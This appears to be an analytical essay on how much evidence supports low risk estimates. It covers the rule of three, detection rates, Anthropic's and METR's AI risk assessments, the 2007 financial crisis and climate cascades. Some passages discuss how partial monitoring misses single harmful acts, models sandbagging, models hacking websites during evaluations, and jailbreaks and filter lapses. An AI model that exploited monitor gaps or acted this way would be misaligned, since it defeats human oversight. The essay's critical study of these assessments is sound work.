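The dam's owner wants the yearly chance of failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 300,000 years of records without a failure, or 300 years of such records from a thousand similar dams. A single failure in *n* years of combined records would raise the upper limit on the yearly chance from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

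Analysts can easily overcount their trials. Anthropic's 2025 leak test, for example, had 110 clean runs across 11 scenarios. If the runs were all independent, the chance of a leak in such a scenario would be below about 2.7%. But a model may well do the same thing every time it meets the same scenario, in which case the test amounts to only 11 trials and the upper limit rises to about 24%. Even a low limit can leave a large risk if there are many opportunities. A model that leaks once in 10,000 opportunities will leak about a hundred times in a million.

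Engineers usually get below these limits by dividing the problem. If two safeguards each pass 300 tests without a failure, each probably fails less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 tests, whereas testing the whole system to that level would take 30,000. Engineers can skip the other 29,400 tests only by assuming that the safeguards fail independently, and that assumption can be wrong, as the generator in the flooded room shows.

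### When the absence of incidents counts

A clean record is evidence only if someone would probably have noticed the event. Suppose the dam's engineers think there is a 10% chance of a crack below the waterline, and they send down a diver who would find a crack 90% of the time. If the diver finds nothing, the chance of a crack falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the water is so muddy that the diver would find an existing crack only 10% of the time, the chance of a crack falls only to about 9%. The diver's report is the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know how clear the water was.

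The rule of three needs the same correction. If *d* is the probability that someone notices an event when it happens, each trial produces a recorded event with probability *p* × *d*, and the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*).

When observers notice one event in ten, a clean record of 30,000 trials supports a claim of 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic's February 2026 report contains a strong and a weak example of evidence for a low estimate. Both concern universal jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards on nearly any question in an area. Anthropic had learned of no publicly known ones since May 2025. This absence is decent evidence because "publicly known" meant that an ordinary internet search would find them. Contractors Anthropic paid to look in private and criminal forums also found none, but the company conceded that this might reflect "a failure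 to access the spaces where they might be found". It was right to concede this, so the second search adds little.

Developers rely on a similar argument when they monitor their own models. thezvi reports that one of Anthropic's monitors reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in its most common coding tools. A second filter then removes false alarms, and in two test cases it also removed most of the true ones. Suppose a monitor sees a quarter of all actions and its filter keeps half of the true alarms. It would catch a single harmful act with probability 0.125. Its chance of catching at least one of twenty such acts is

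1 − 0.875²⁰ ≈ 93%.

The absence of alerts from that monitor is therefore good evidence against a long campaign but poor evidence against a single act. Anthropic runs other monitors, including one that reads all of the model's output from the most common tools, so its real coverage is better than in this example. The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell which actions the monitor will read.

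Some misbehaviour is hard to see even with complete coverage. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that sandbagging is "inherently hard to detect", because deliberately poor work looks much like ordinary poor work. The post also says that Anthropic published its August report before reviewing the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) involving its model Mythos 5. For anything in those transcripts, *d* is zero until someone reads them.

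A rate based on known incidents can be too low if some incidents were missed or the denominator is too large. Anthropic's three known website hacks in 141,006 evaluation runs give a rate of about 1 in 47,000. US Representative Greg Casar demanded information about the hacks, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which models, period and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. The letter describes the 141,006 as the runs Anthropic reviewed, while thezvi describes them as runs in which a model had unintended internet access. If only some of the reviewed runs had that access, the rate among those was higher than 1 in 47,000.

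### Experiments and capability tests

When nobody has a useful record of incidents, a developer can run a controlled experiment. One group does a task with the AI model, a similar group does it without, and the difference shows how much the model helped. Anthropic used this design to assess known chemical and biological weapons. Participants had two days to write a plan, one group with only the internet and another with a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results.

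In the figures Anthropic published in February, the control group scored 25%, the group using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was a 2.8-fold improvement, or a score of about 70%. Given the published margins of 11 points for Sonnet 4 and 13 points for Opus 4, their scores could be as high as 53% and 76%, respectively. The trial is therefore decent evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4 was, and Anthropic sensibly gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards.

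The trial is much weaker evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. Every participant using Opus 4 produced a plan with critical failures. If there had been 30 of them, this result would show only that fewer than about one in ten such people would succeed, by the rule of three. Anthropic says its results are hard to apply to the real world because it doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagree about how important hands-on experience is, and it has to test models on safe stand-ins for the dangerous work.

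Most capability tests have no comparison group and only count how many problems a model solves. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the evaluations in use, only these had published results that outsiders could clearly interpret, because they usually come with sample questions. For the rest, developers had not published enough for readers to tell what a score meant.

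A capability test can support a low estimate only when the model does badly despite having good tools, enough computing time and several attempts. Without these, the model may fail because of a poor setup. A high score means that the test can no longer rule the danger out, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the real task may be much harder than the test. As models improve, developers therefore lose this kind of evidence one test at a time and tend to fall back on judgment.

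### Judgment and analogy

The better forms of expert elicitation include a test of the experts' accuracy. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the organisers mix the real questions with others whose answers they already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on those. The results often show overconfidence, in that people who say they are 90% sure the answer lies within a range are right much less often than that.

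Comparing experts' estimates with resolved questions can't confirm very low probabilities. To show that events an expert rates at 1 in 1,000 really are that rare, the organisers would need about 3,000 resolved questions of that kind, and none of the events could have happened. They usually have a dozen or two questions. Elicitation can reasonably support an estimate of a few per cent, but anything much lower depends on splitting the event into steps and multiplying the estimated probabilities.

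Anthropic did this for novel biological weapons in its August report, though apparently without a formal elicitation. According to thezvi, the company put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%. It put the chance that an attempt succeeds at another 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. For one group this gives

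low: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per decade;

high: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻³ per decade.

With ten such groups, the total runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range that matches the one thezvi reports. Anthropic considers 1 in 50 to be on the high side, but thezvi objects that the company itself thinks someone is probably already making an attempt. If one group is certain to try, that group alone carries a 2% risk per decade at the high end, equal to the earlier total for all ten. Publishing the factors was still better than giving a verbal rating, because thezvi could say which one he disputed.

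Analogy with earlier systems is weaker evidence than it may seem. If ten previous models caused no catastrophe, the exact version of the rule of three still puts the upper bound on the next one's probability of causing one at 26%, and that assumes the next model resembles the others. In February, no one in Anthropic's staff survey rated the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the step before it, so the analogy was reasonable for Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview came two months later, and thezvi calls the jump from Opus 4.6 to that model "several release cycles big", so an assessor would have been wrong to apply the evidence on Opus 4.6 to it.

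### Anthropic's case on automated research

Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for automated research covered two dangers. AI could advance some technical field so quickly that it upset the balance of power between nations, or models with dangerous aims could use the new technology themselves.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that AI research could stand in for other fields because Anthropic understood it best. The company said this was enough to consider the risk "low for the time being". Two pages later it called the risk "very low", citing the same limits on the model's abilities and no further evidence.

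The tests gave little support for either wording. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21 out of 45 hard programming problems, which leaves room for improvement. But it was at or near the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On a second set it scored 0.613. Anthropic had planned to rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher only if it scored below 0.6, so it could not use this test to rule that out for Opus 4.6. The designer of the tests had chosen 0.6 by judgment, and Anthropic might have argued that this threshold was too low. Instead it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

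The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought this more than 50% likely. Staff thought the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

METR saw the questionnaire and other unpublished material, and in May 2026 it released two versions of its assessment. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* allows for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommends the original version, which covers the section as Anthropic first published it.

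The most serious problem was the wording of the answers, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was one in a million. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have published the same sentence. METR suggested adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

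Five of the 16 respondents at first chose a higher answer, which Anthropic disclosed in its technical document on Opus 4.6 but not in the risk report's summary of the survey. Staff then contacted those five, who, according to Anthropic, had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the estimate but could hardly raise it. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them.

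One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as agreement with the others. According to METR, it would have been more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR's original review called the miscount a significant issue. METR dropped it and a smaller point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. The smaller point was that the questionnaire had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, and Anthropic had omitted that word, which made its result sound slightly stronger.

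The questionnaire may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor, as it did the small sample.

A larger sample would have been of limited help. Sixteen matching answers can show, at best, that no more than about 17% of similar staff would disagree. They don't limit the chance that the shared opinion is wrong, and colleagues who use the same model for the same work will tend to make the same mistake.

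METR's experiments on programmers made it doubt that people can judge AI's usefulness accurately. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. A similar error at Anthropic would make the survey too cautious, but the questionnaire's wording biased it towards optimism. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the survey can't support a precise claim in either direction.

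Anthropic has a reasonable defence of the survey. Replacing one entry-level researcher is much easier than automating a whole field, so the risk should be well below the probability staff gave the easier task. If that probability is below 50%, and full automation would follow in one case out of twenty, the chance of full automation is below 2.5%. A catastrophe would also require something else to go wrong. But Anthropic did not estimate these later probabilities, which would have to account for nearly all of the reduction from "below 50%" to "very low".

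### The proxy and the missing pathway

The second step of Anthropic's argument used AI research as a proxy for every other field. This works if AI would automate AI research before fields such as weapons development. METR thought that was probably true, but it wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing models with human experts in different fields. Anthropic had only said that it understood AI research best, which is a good reason to measure that field but doesn't show that danger would appear there first.

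METR's other objection concerned the pathway that Anthropic's argument missed, a large acceleration without full automation. In METR's example, AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people decide what to study. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

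If automation makes 90% of the work 20 times faster (*f* = 0.9, *s* = 20), the work as a whole goes about seven times faster, even though humans still choose every question. The real speedup might be lower because of waits for computer time. Still, evidence that full automation is unlikely does not show that a sevenfold speedup is unlikely.

Anthropic's own survey hinted at this pathway. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. METR's trial showed that people are bad at estimating this, and doubling each person's output need not make the field advance twice as fast. Even so, the survey suggested that the model made staff much more productive, and Anthropic's argument covered only whether it could replace them.

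METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. The lack of reports is evidence because many people would want to announce such an achievement and others would notice its results. It is weaker evidence that no company or government has automated its research in secret. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report.

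A correct conclusion based on poor evidence is still a problem, because the same method would have led to the same conclusion about a more dangerous model. The months of public use also came after February, so Anthropic could not have cited them when it made the claim.

### What Anthropic changed in August

The August report used a different threshold to address METR's missing pathway. According to thezvi, Anthropic now asks whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to help, and treats a doubling as an early warning. It most fears that automated research will compound until effective scale grows a thousandfold, or far more, in a single year. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace.

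Anthropic also introduced a test on which its models can still improve. It measures whether a model can find the underlying cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is a judgment, like the 0.6 before it, and finding the cause of a known problem isn't the same as choosing what to research. But Anthropic has stated the figure while its models are still below it, so outsiders can see how quickly the gap closes.

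Anthropic also made some attempt to support the proxy by looking at robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors and several other fields. It mostly concluded that it was too early for AI to have sped them up much. The evidence is thin. According to thezvi, the estimate of a 10% acceleration in robotics came from one interview. Still, a weak estimate for a named field is easier to check than a general statement about which field Anthropic knows best.

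The staff evidence had also changed. According to thezvi, substantial numbers of engineers now said AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic rated the risk "low", with less confidence than before. ai.rud.is says the rating stayed at "low", but it was "very low" in February. The February section used both terms, which may explain the error.

### The "other threat variants"

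In its February section on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gave less evidence for each of the other routes than for the main scenario, in which an attacker uses a publicly known jailbreak to get months of help from a well-protected model. Anthropic spent a page on evidence for that scenario. It then covered seven other routes in about the same space, under the heading "Other threat variants", and described them as less likely "in our view".

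An attacker might find a private jailbreak, buy one, exploit an exemption Anthropic had granted to a trusted customer, steal the model, use a copy that someone else had stolen and released, or piece together what they needed from the answers to innocent-looking questions. Anthropic redacted the seventh route entirely. That may be the right decision for public safety, but only a reviewer with access to the unredacted text can judge whether the company had good reason to think that route unlikely.

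The support for the six visible routes varies a good deal. For private jailbreaks, Anthropic pointed to a programme that paid outside hackers for successful attacks and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. It argued that fairly extensive testing had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, most of which seemed to make the model less capable. It didn't give the number, and it described its testing for this loss of capability as limited. For theft, it referred readers to an appendix on security. For a purchase on the black market, it argued that several unlikely things would have to happen together, but gave no figure for any of them. For innocent-looking questions, it said that it had designed its filters to limit such tactics, which describes an intention rather than a result.

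Later evidence weakened the argument about private jailbreaks. Thezvi reads the August report as showing that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If one capable group can regularly find what 100 paid hackers miss, the hackers' results were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could find.

Anthropic also never added up the risk from the seven routes. If each were a tenth as likely as the main scenario, together they would add 70% to the risk. Anthropic called most of them "unlikely", which is too vague to show whether 70% is too high or too low.

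In a footnote, Anthropic considered what would happen if its filters stopped working for a time and harmful questions got answers. It regarded this as worse than a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, but wrote, "We expect such events to be rare." It gave no record of past failures to support this. The pathway was already open when Anthropic wrote the footnote, because the filters had been off on the contractor platforms for about nine months.

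Anthropic regularly sent identical test questions to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that the filters blocked the same content on each. Including the contractor platforms in this check would probably have exposed the failure within days. Anthropic therefore had evidence that its filters worked on the three platforms it tested, but its low rating covered every platform.

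Outside specialists could have questioned the sourcing of this passage if they had been given the unpublished data and answers to their follow-up questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has since written a report on one of Anthropic's risk reports. It knows the subject well because it advised Anthropic on the threat models in February and helped to build several of the tests. That involvement also makes it less independent than a reviewer who was new to the material.

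### What a citation has to do

In both cases, Anthropic had some evidence for its claims. The problem was often the connection between the claims and the evidence, which a citation is supposed to supply.

A citation should lead the reader to the data. Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 staff thought the model met the threshold was a summary of a summary. A reader could have learned from the technical document on Opus 4.6 that five people first answered otherwise, but would have needed METR's correspondence with the company to learn about the missing answer. Anthropic could have published the questions and a count of the answers, before and after the follow-up, in a few lines without revealing anything dangerous.

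The evidence also has to be about the same thing as the claim. Anthropic's table of biological tests lists Opus 4's planning trial results under Opus 4.6, because the company had not repeated the trial. Anthropic clearly labels the substitution, and it does little harm there, since the company was already treating Opus 4.6 as potentially dangerous. Substitution matters more for the models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic justifies those safeguards by the models' limited abilities, and the trial result it gives for them is Sonnet 4's. But Haiku 4.5 also has the lighter safeguards, and it outscored Sonnet 4 on one of the longer tests, reaching 0.76 against a threshold of 0.8. To apply the trial result to Haiku 4.5, Anthropic would need to argue that people using it would have done no better than people using Sonnet 4.

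Finally, a citation should show when the evidence was collected, because evidence about AI models goes out of date in months. Anthropic noted that some staff in its survey had been using unfinished versions of Opus 4.6, but did not say how many or for how long. METR asked for both details in future surveys. The August report is clearer about dates. According to thezvi, it covers events up to 15 July but also describes a training error that Anthropic says it discovered later.

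## Risks that spread through connected systems

Lenders who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, whereas the water behind a dam rises at the same speed whether or not people downstream are worried. When people react to a danger in ways that enlarge it, an assessor can have excellent evidence about the first loss and still badly underestimate the total.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, a paper on the worst possible results of climate change, define systemic risk as "the potential for individual disruptions or failures to cascade into a system-wide failure". A cascade is a series of harms in which each sets off the next, as when a drought ruins a harvest, exporting countries ban food sales, and riots bring down a government that depends on imports. A risk factor is anything that raises the chance of other catastrophes, even if it does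 little harm by itself. A long economic depression would be one if it made war more likely. (EU law gives "systemic risk" a different meaning for large AI models.)

### Where multiplication breaks down

An engineer who multiplies probabilities along a chain assumes that events run through it once, from the first step to the last. With feedback, the last step acts on the first. Suppose banks lose $100 billion and sell assets to raise cash. The sales push down prices, so each dollar of loss causes another *r* dollars of loss elsewhere, which forces more sales. If the first loss is *L*, the total is

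*L* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *L* ÷ (1 − *r*), for *r* below 1.

The banks' first loss of $100 billion grows to a total of $200 billion if *r* is 0.5, $1 trillion if it is 0.9, and $2 trillion if it is 0.95. If *r* reaches 1, losses grow until something outside the loop stops them, such as a central bank that lends to everyone. An analyst who knows *L* exactly but can't tell whether *r* is 0.5 or 0.95 knows the total only to within a factor of ten. A small first loss is therefore not enough to justify dismissing a pathway.

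Multiplying the probabilities along a single chain also understates the risk when many chains lead to the same outcome. A chain of six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the steps before it, has a probability of one in a million. But if any of three different events could serve as each step, each with the same 1 in 10 chance, there are 3⁶ = 729 such chains, and their combined probability could be about 7 in 10,000.

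An assessor can avoid listing the causal chains by treating the hazard as a risk factor, as Anthropic did when it weighed sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of a later catastrophe. If other catastrophes have a combined probability of 5% this century and the hazard raises that to 5.1%, it contributes 1 in 1,000. This calculation includes routes nobody has thought of, but the assessor still has to estimate the increase.

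### Subprime mortgages in 2007

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. In the years before 2007, American lenders sold many of these loans to firms that bundled them into securities, which investors around the world bought. When house prices stopped rising, more borrowers fell behind on their payments.

Bernanke (2007), in *The economic outlook*, told Congress on 28 March as chairman of the US Federal Reserve that the effect of the trouble in subprime mortgages on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". His evidence was that mortgages to borrowers with good credit and mortgages with fixed interest rates were doing well. The trouble was in variable-rate subprime loans, which made up a little less than 10% of all mortgages. Employment was still growing, and housing had not yet dragged down other sectors.

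Bernanke also listed ways he could be wrong. The housing slump might deepen, or it might spill over more strongly into jobs and consumer spending. Both pathways ran through builders and households. He did not list the pathway through the short-term borrowing of banks and investment funds, which turned out to cause most of the damage.

In April, the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Press points for Chapter 1* (2007) reported that none of the risks it examined directly threatened financial stability, but that trouble in one could make investors reconsider the others, and growing links between markets could amplify a shock. IMF staff described a more ordinary channel when they presented the findings. According to the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2007), lenders might tighten their conditions and further weaken home sales.

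The IMF also relied on stress tests that investment banks had run on the securities. The trade publication Mortgage Daily quotes the IMF's conclusion that "most investors" who held subprime loans through these securities would not lose money even if house prices fell nationwide by a record amount. The scenario was severe, but whether most investors would lose money was the wrong thing to test, because the financial system could be in danger even if most were safe, provided that the others had borrowed heavily and nobody knew who they were.

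Estimates of direct subprime losses were small compared with what followed. CNNMoney's *Bernanke* (2007) reports that Bernanke gave Congress a range of $50 billion to $100 billion in July. National Mortgage News' *Bernanke forecasts $100B in subprime losses* reports his later estimate of about $100 billion so far and possibly "several multiples of that". Even hundreds of billions would have been no more than world stock markets sometimes lose in a day without lasting harm.

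Bernanke (2010) told the commission that investigated the financial crisis that subprime losses were its most prominent trigger but were too small to account for it by themselves. He explained the gap by distinguishing the triggers that started the crisis from the vulnerabilities that amplified it.

The amplification began with short-term loans. IKB, a medium-sized German bank, had set up a company called Rhineland that held long-term securities. Rhineland paid for them by issuing commercial paper, which is debt due within weeks or months, so it constantly needed new lenders to replace the old ones. None of its securities was in default, and only some were linked to subprime loans. But lenders stopped lending because they worried that rating agencies would downgrade the securities. On 30 July 2007, IKB announced that it needed a rescue.

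Lenders then pulled back from similar companies, including ones that probably held no subprime loans, because leaving was easier and safer than checking what they held. In August, the amount of such paper outstanding in the United States fell by almost $200 billion. The companies turned to the banks that had promised to support them, and banks became reluctant to lend to each other.

A second loop involved loans backed by securities. The lender advances less than the securities are worth, and the difference is called a haircut. With a 10% haircut, a firm with $10 billion of its own money can hold $100 billion of securities. If lenders raise the haircut to 20%, the firm can hold only $50 billion and has to sell half of its securities. These sales push down the price, which weakens every other firm with similar securities, and lenders raise their haircuts again. According to Bernanke, this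 loop was especially important before the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, and again that autumn.

The crisis also increased the losses that had triggered it. Bernanke noted that subprime losses would have been much smaller if the panic had not damaged the economy and house prices. An estimate of *L* that was right for a calm economy would therefore have been too low once this feedback began.

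History seemed to support the early optimism. In a speech excerpted by Wrightson, a financial research firm, Bernanke said that the collapse of internet company shares a few years earlier had shaped policymakers' expectations. *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (Bernanke, 2012) put the paper losses from that collapse at more than $8 trillion, compared with nearly $7 trillion from the fall in house prices, yet the share collapse led to only a mild recession. He thought the main difference was that many kinds of investors had shared the losses on shares, whereas the mortgage losses hit a few heavily indebted firms at the centre of the system.

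Later reviews criticized the IMF itself more than its list of risks. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Banerji, 2010) found that the IMF's reports had identified several of the relevant weaknesses, but without enough emphasis and with critical omissions. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink and intellectual deference to the institutions the IMF was supposed to watch, among other causes. It also said the IMF had failed to connect its work on economies with its work on banks.

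Bernanke did hedge his judgement in March 2007, and most housing slumps don't end in a panic. But his evidence was only about whether defaults would spread from one group of borrowers to another. To dismiss the wider danger, he also needed to know who held the securities and how they paid for them. Many of the firms holding them didn't have to report this to any regulator, so the Federal Reserve could see little of this pathway.

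### How regulators now look for amplification

Bernanke (2013) considered whether anyone can reliably identify systemic risks in advance. He again separated triggers from vulnerabilities, which include heavy borrowing, long-term assets funded by short-term loans, and close links between firms. Regulators can look for these vulnerabilities without having to predict the next trigger.

A supervisory stress test examines how much loss a bank could absorb. The regulator writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, estimates each bank's losses over the next two years or so, and checks whether the bank would still have enough capital. The Federal Reserve first did this for the largest American banks in 2009. The test helped restore confidence, but it also showed that many banks' systems could not quickly calculate how much the banks stood to lose if another firm failed.

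In the simplest version, the regulator fixes the scenario at the start, so a bank that sells assets to survive doesn't make the scenario worse for the others. This sets *r* to zero. To include some of the feedback, analysts build network models, in which banks are points and the loans between them are lines. They simulate one bank's failure, pass its losses along the lines, and see which banks fail next.

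Suppose Bank A fails while owing $10 billion to Bank B, which gets back 40% of it. B loses $6 billion but survives because it has $8 billion of capital. A model that includes only loans would show no contagion. But B also holds $100 billion of the same securities as A. If the sale of A's holdings lowers their price by 3%, B loses another $3 billion and fails, exposing its own lenders to losses. Early models that included only the loans between banks usually showed little contagion, which could have served as a reason to dismiss the risk.

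Regulators have since added forced sales to some of their models. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England went further and asked roughly fifty banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock. It could then check whether their plans were compatible, since the firms can't all sell to each other.

Some channels remain difficult to model. In August 2007, lenders stopped lending to companies that had no bad loans, and a map of who owed what to whom would have shown no link between those companies and subprime mortgages. Data on lightly regulated lenders are still incomplete. A stress test can also miss risks that its scenario leaves out. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's main stress test scenario for 2022 had interest rates staying very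 low, and the bank was not yet subject to the test anyway.

### War, famine and climate change

Few researchers think heat or flooding could directly kill everyone. Researchers disagree about the indirect pathways, in which a hotter climate leads to hunger, failed states or war between nuclear powers.

Kemp and colleagues call for much more research on these pathways and give four reasons for concern. Climate changes have contributed to the fall of past societies and to mass extinctions. A warmer climate could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain many systems at once until they fail together, as they did in the financial crisis. It could also leave the world less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. They call this last danger a latent risk, one that lies dormant until conditions change.

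In the four largest maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. If emissions and population both grow fairly quickly, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today.

The link between crop failure and societal collapse depends much more on judgement. Kemp and colleagues compare the hottest future regions with today's fragile states and find a large overlap, but they acknowledge that an index of present fragility is a rough proxy for conditions in 2070. They also advise caution about lessons from premodern societies, which lacked modern food distribution. They give no overall probability and claim only that a global catastrophe is plausible and that researchers have neglected it.

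In contrast, *Climate change and longtermism* (Halstead, 2022) quantifies the indirect risk that climate change leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Halstead's best guess is about 1 in 100,000, and he says he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. He wrote the report as part of the research for a book on why the distant future matters morally, to find out whether climate change deserves more attention than other threats.

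Halstead has decent evidence for the early part of his argument. On current policies he expects about 2.7°C of warming, with a 5% chance of 4°C. Studies suggest that even at 4°C the average person would have more food than today, because farming will have improved. In economic models that add up damage sector by sector, 4°C of warming costs about 5% of world output, though he acknowledges these models leave out tipping points and conflict.

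Halstead then follows the pathway he considers most plausible, in which damage to farming causes civil conflict, which causes war between states. Researchers agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty and weak government, but they strongly disagree about the future. There is some evidence that countries with civil conflicts get into more military disputes with their neighbours. Halstead relies mainly on his own judgement for the step from there to war between major powers. He finds it hard to see how climate change could be an important cause of war between the United States and China or Russia, and thinks it is more likely to matter in India's disputes with Pakistan and China. He says there is "essentially no literature" on many of these questions.

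Halstead's estimate depends heavily on the later steps. If a war between major powers had a 1% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, his best guess of 1 in 100,000 would mean that climate change raises the chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points. If climate change raised it by one percentage point instead, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. No available evidence can distinguish between an increase of 0.1 points and one of 1 point. His upper figure of 1 in 1,000 isn't a bounding estimate either, because it is the highest figure he could get from his own model.

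Halstead and Kemp and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Kemp and colleagues expect warming of 2.1°C to 3.9°C by 2100 on the current trajectory, and Halstead's central figure is well inside that range. They also mean different things by catastrophe. For Kemp and colleagues, a catastrophe kills at least a quarter of the world's population, or about 2 billion people, and severely disrupts systems such as the food supply. Such a disaster would probably leave billions of survivors who could rebuild, so it could be fairly likely even if Halstead is right about extinction and permanent collapse.

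Critics of "Climate Endgame" have concentrated on the warming it considers. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected in a letter to the same journal that climate researchers already focus too much on emissions scenarios that now look implausible. This objection weakens the paper's maps, which use high-emission scenarios. Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic risks are still plausible and neglected. Their point about neglect mostly holds, because a study can assume extreme warming without examining its effects on governments. In a review they cite of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% of the papers discussed more extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

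Halstead's critics say that he gives no evidence for treating other indirect routes to collapse as negligible. He has asked which mechanisms they have in mind, and argues that their reasoning implies an implausibly high total risk. If climate change adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage point of existential risk through cascades, he says, then so should dozens of other problems, such as badly priced water and antibiotic resistance, and humanity would be almost certainly doomed.

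This is a good argument against the top of that range, since a hundred problems that each add a full percentage point would add up to 100%. But at 0.01 points each, a hundred problems add only 1%, and 0.01 points is ten times Halstead's best guess. The contributions also overlap. If a war needs both a famine and a failed state, preventing either one would prevent the war, so an analyst can correctly attribute the whole risk to each.

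Readers checked the report unevenly. An early commenter counted about 60 comments and found almost no technical criticism among them. Another then checked Halstead's figure for the carbon in frozen Arctic ground, about 1 trillion tonnes, against the paper he cites. The figure covers only the top three metres, and the paper gives a known total of 1.3 to 1.6 trillion tonnes. Readers can check claims about warming against published research, but the steps from hunger to world war, which affect the answer most, are much harder for them to correct.

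The forum post *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* defends the conclusion partly on the grounds that 19 experts vetted the report. Their review is reassuring about the climate science, but it adds little support for steps that the report didn't set out for them to read. *Climate change problem profile* puts the indirect risk at "something like 1 in 1,000", as quoted by a commenter, and also describes this estimate as a guess.

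Halstead also offers a general rule that larger direct risks should usually have larger indirect effects. The financial crisis is a strong counterexample. The collapse of internet shares destroyed many times more wealth than subprime defaults did but had far smaller effects, because the indirect harm depended on who bore the losses.

Halstead's evidence is more adequate for his own purpose, deciding what someone should work on next. If pandemics and nuclear war are a hundred times more dangerous than climate change, he can be wrong by a factor of ten and still give the right advice. Someone who wants to leave climate change out of an estimate of total risk needs an upper limit on its contribution that would hold even if the judgements about war were wrong, and Halstead's report doesn't provide one.

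### A slow pathway for AI

Most accounts of catastrophe from AI involve a sudden event, such as a system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls these decisive risks and contrasts them with accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. It quotes Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". An assessor who adopts this definition rules out accumulative risks before estimating anything. METR made a similar exclusion more openly when it placed the indirect undermining of human control out of scope.

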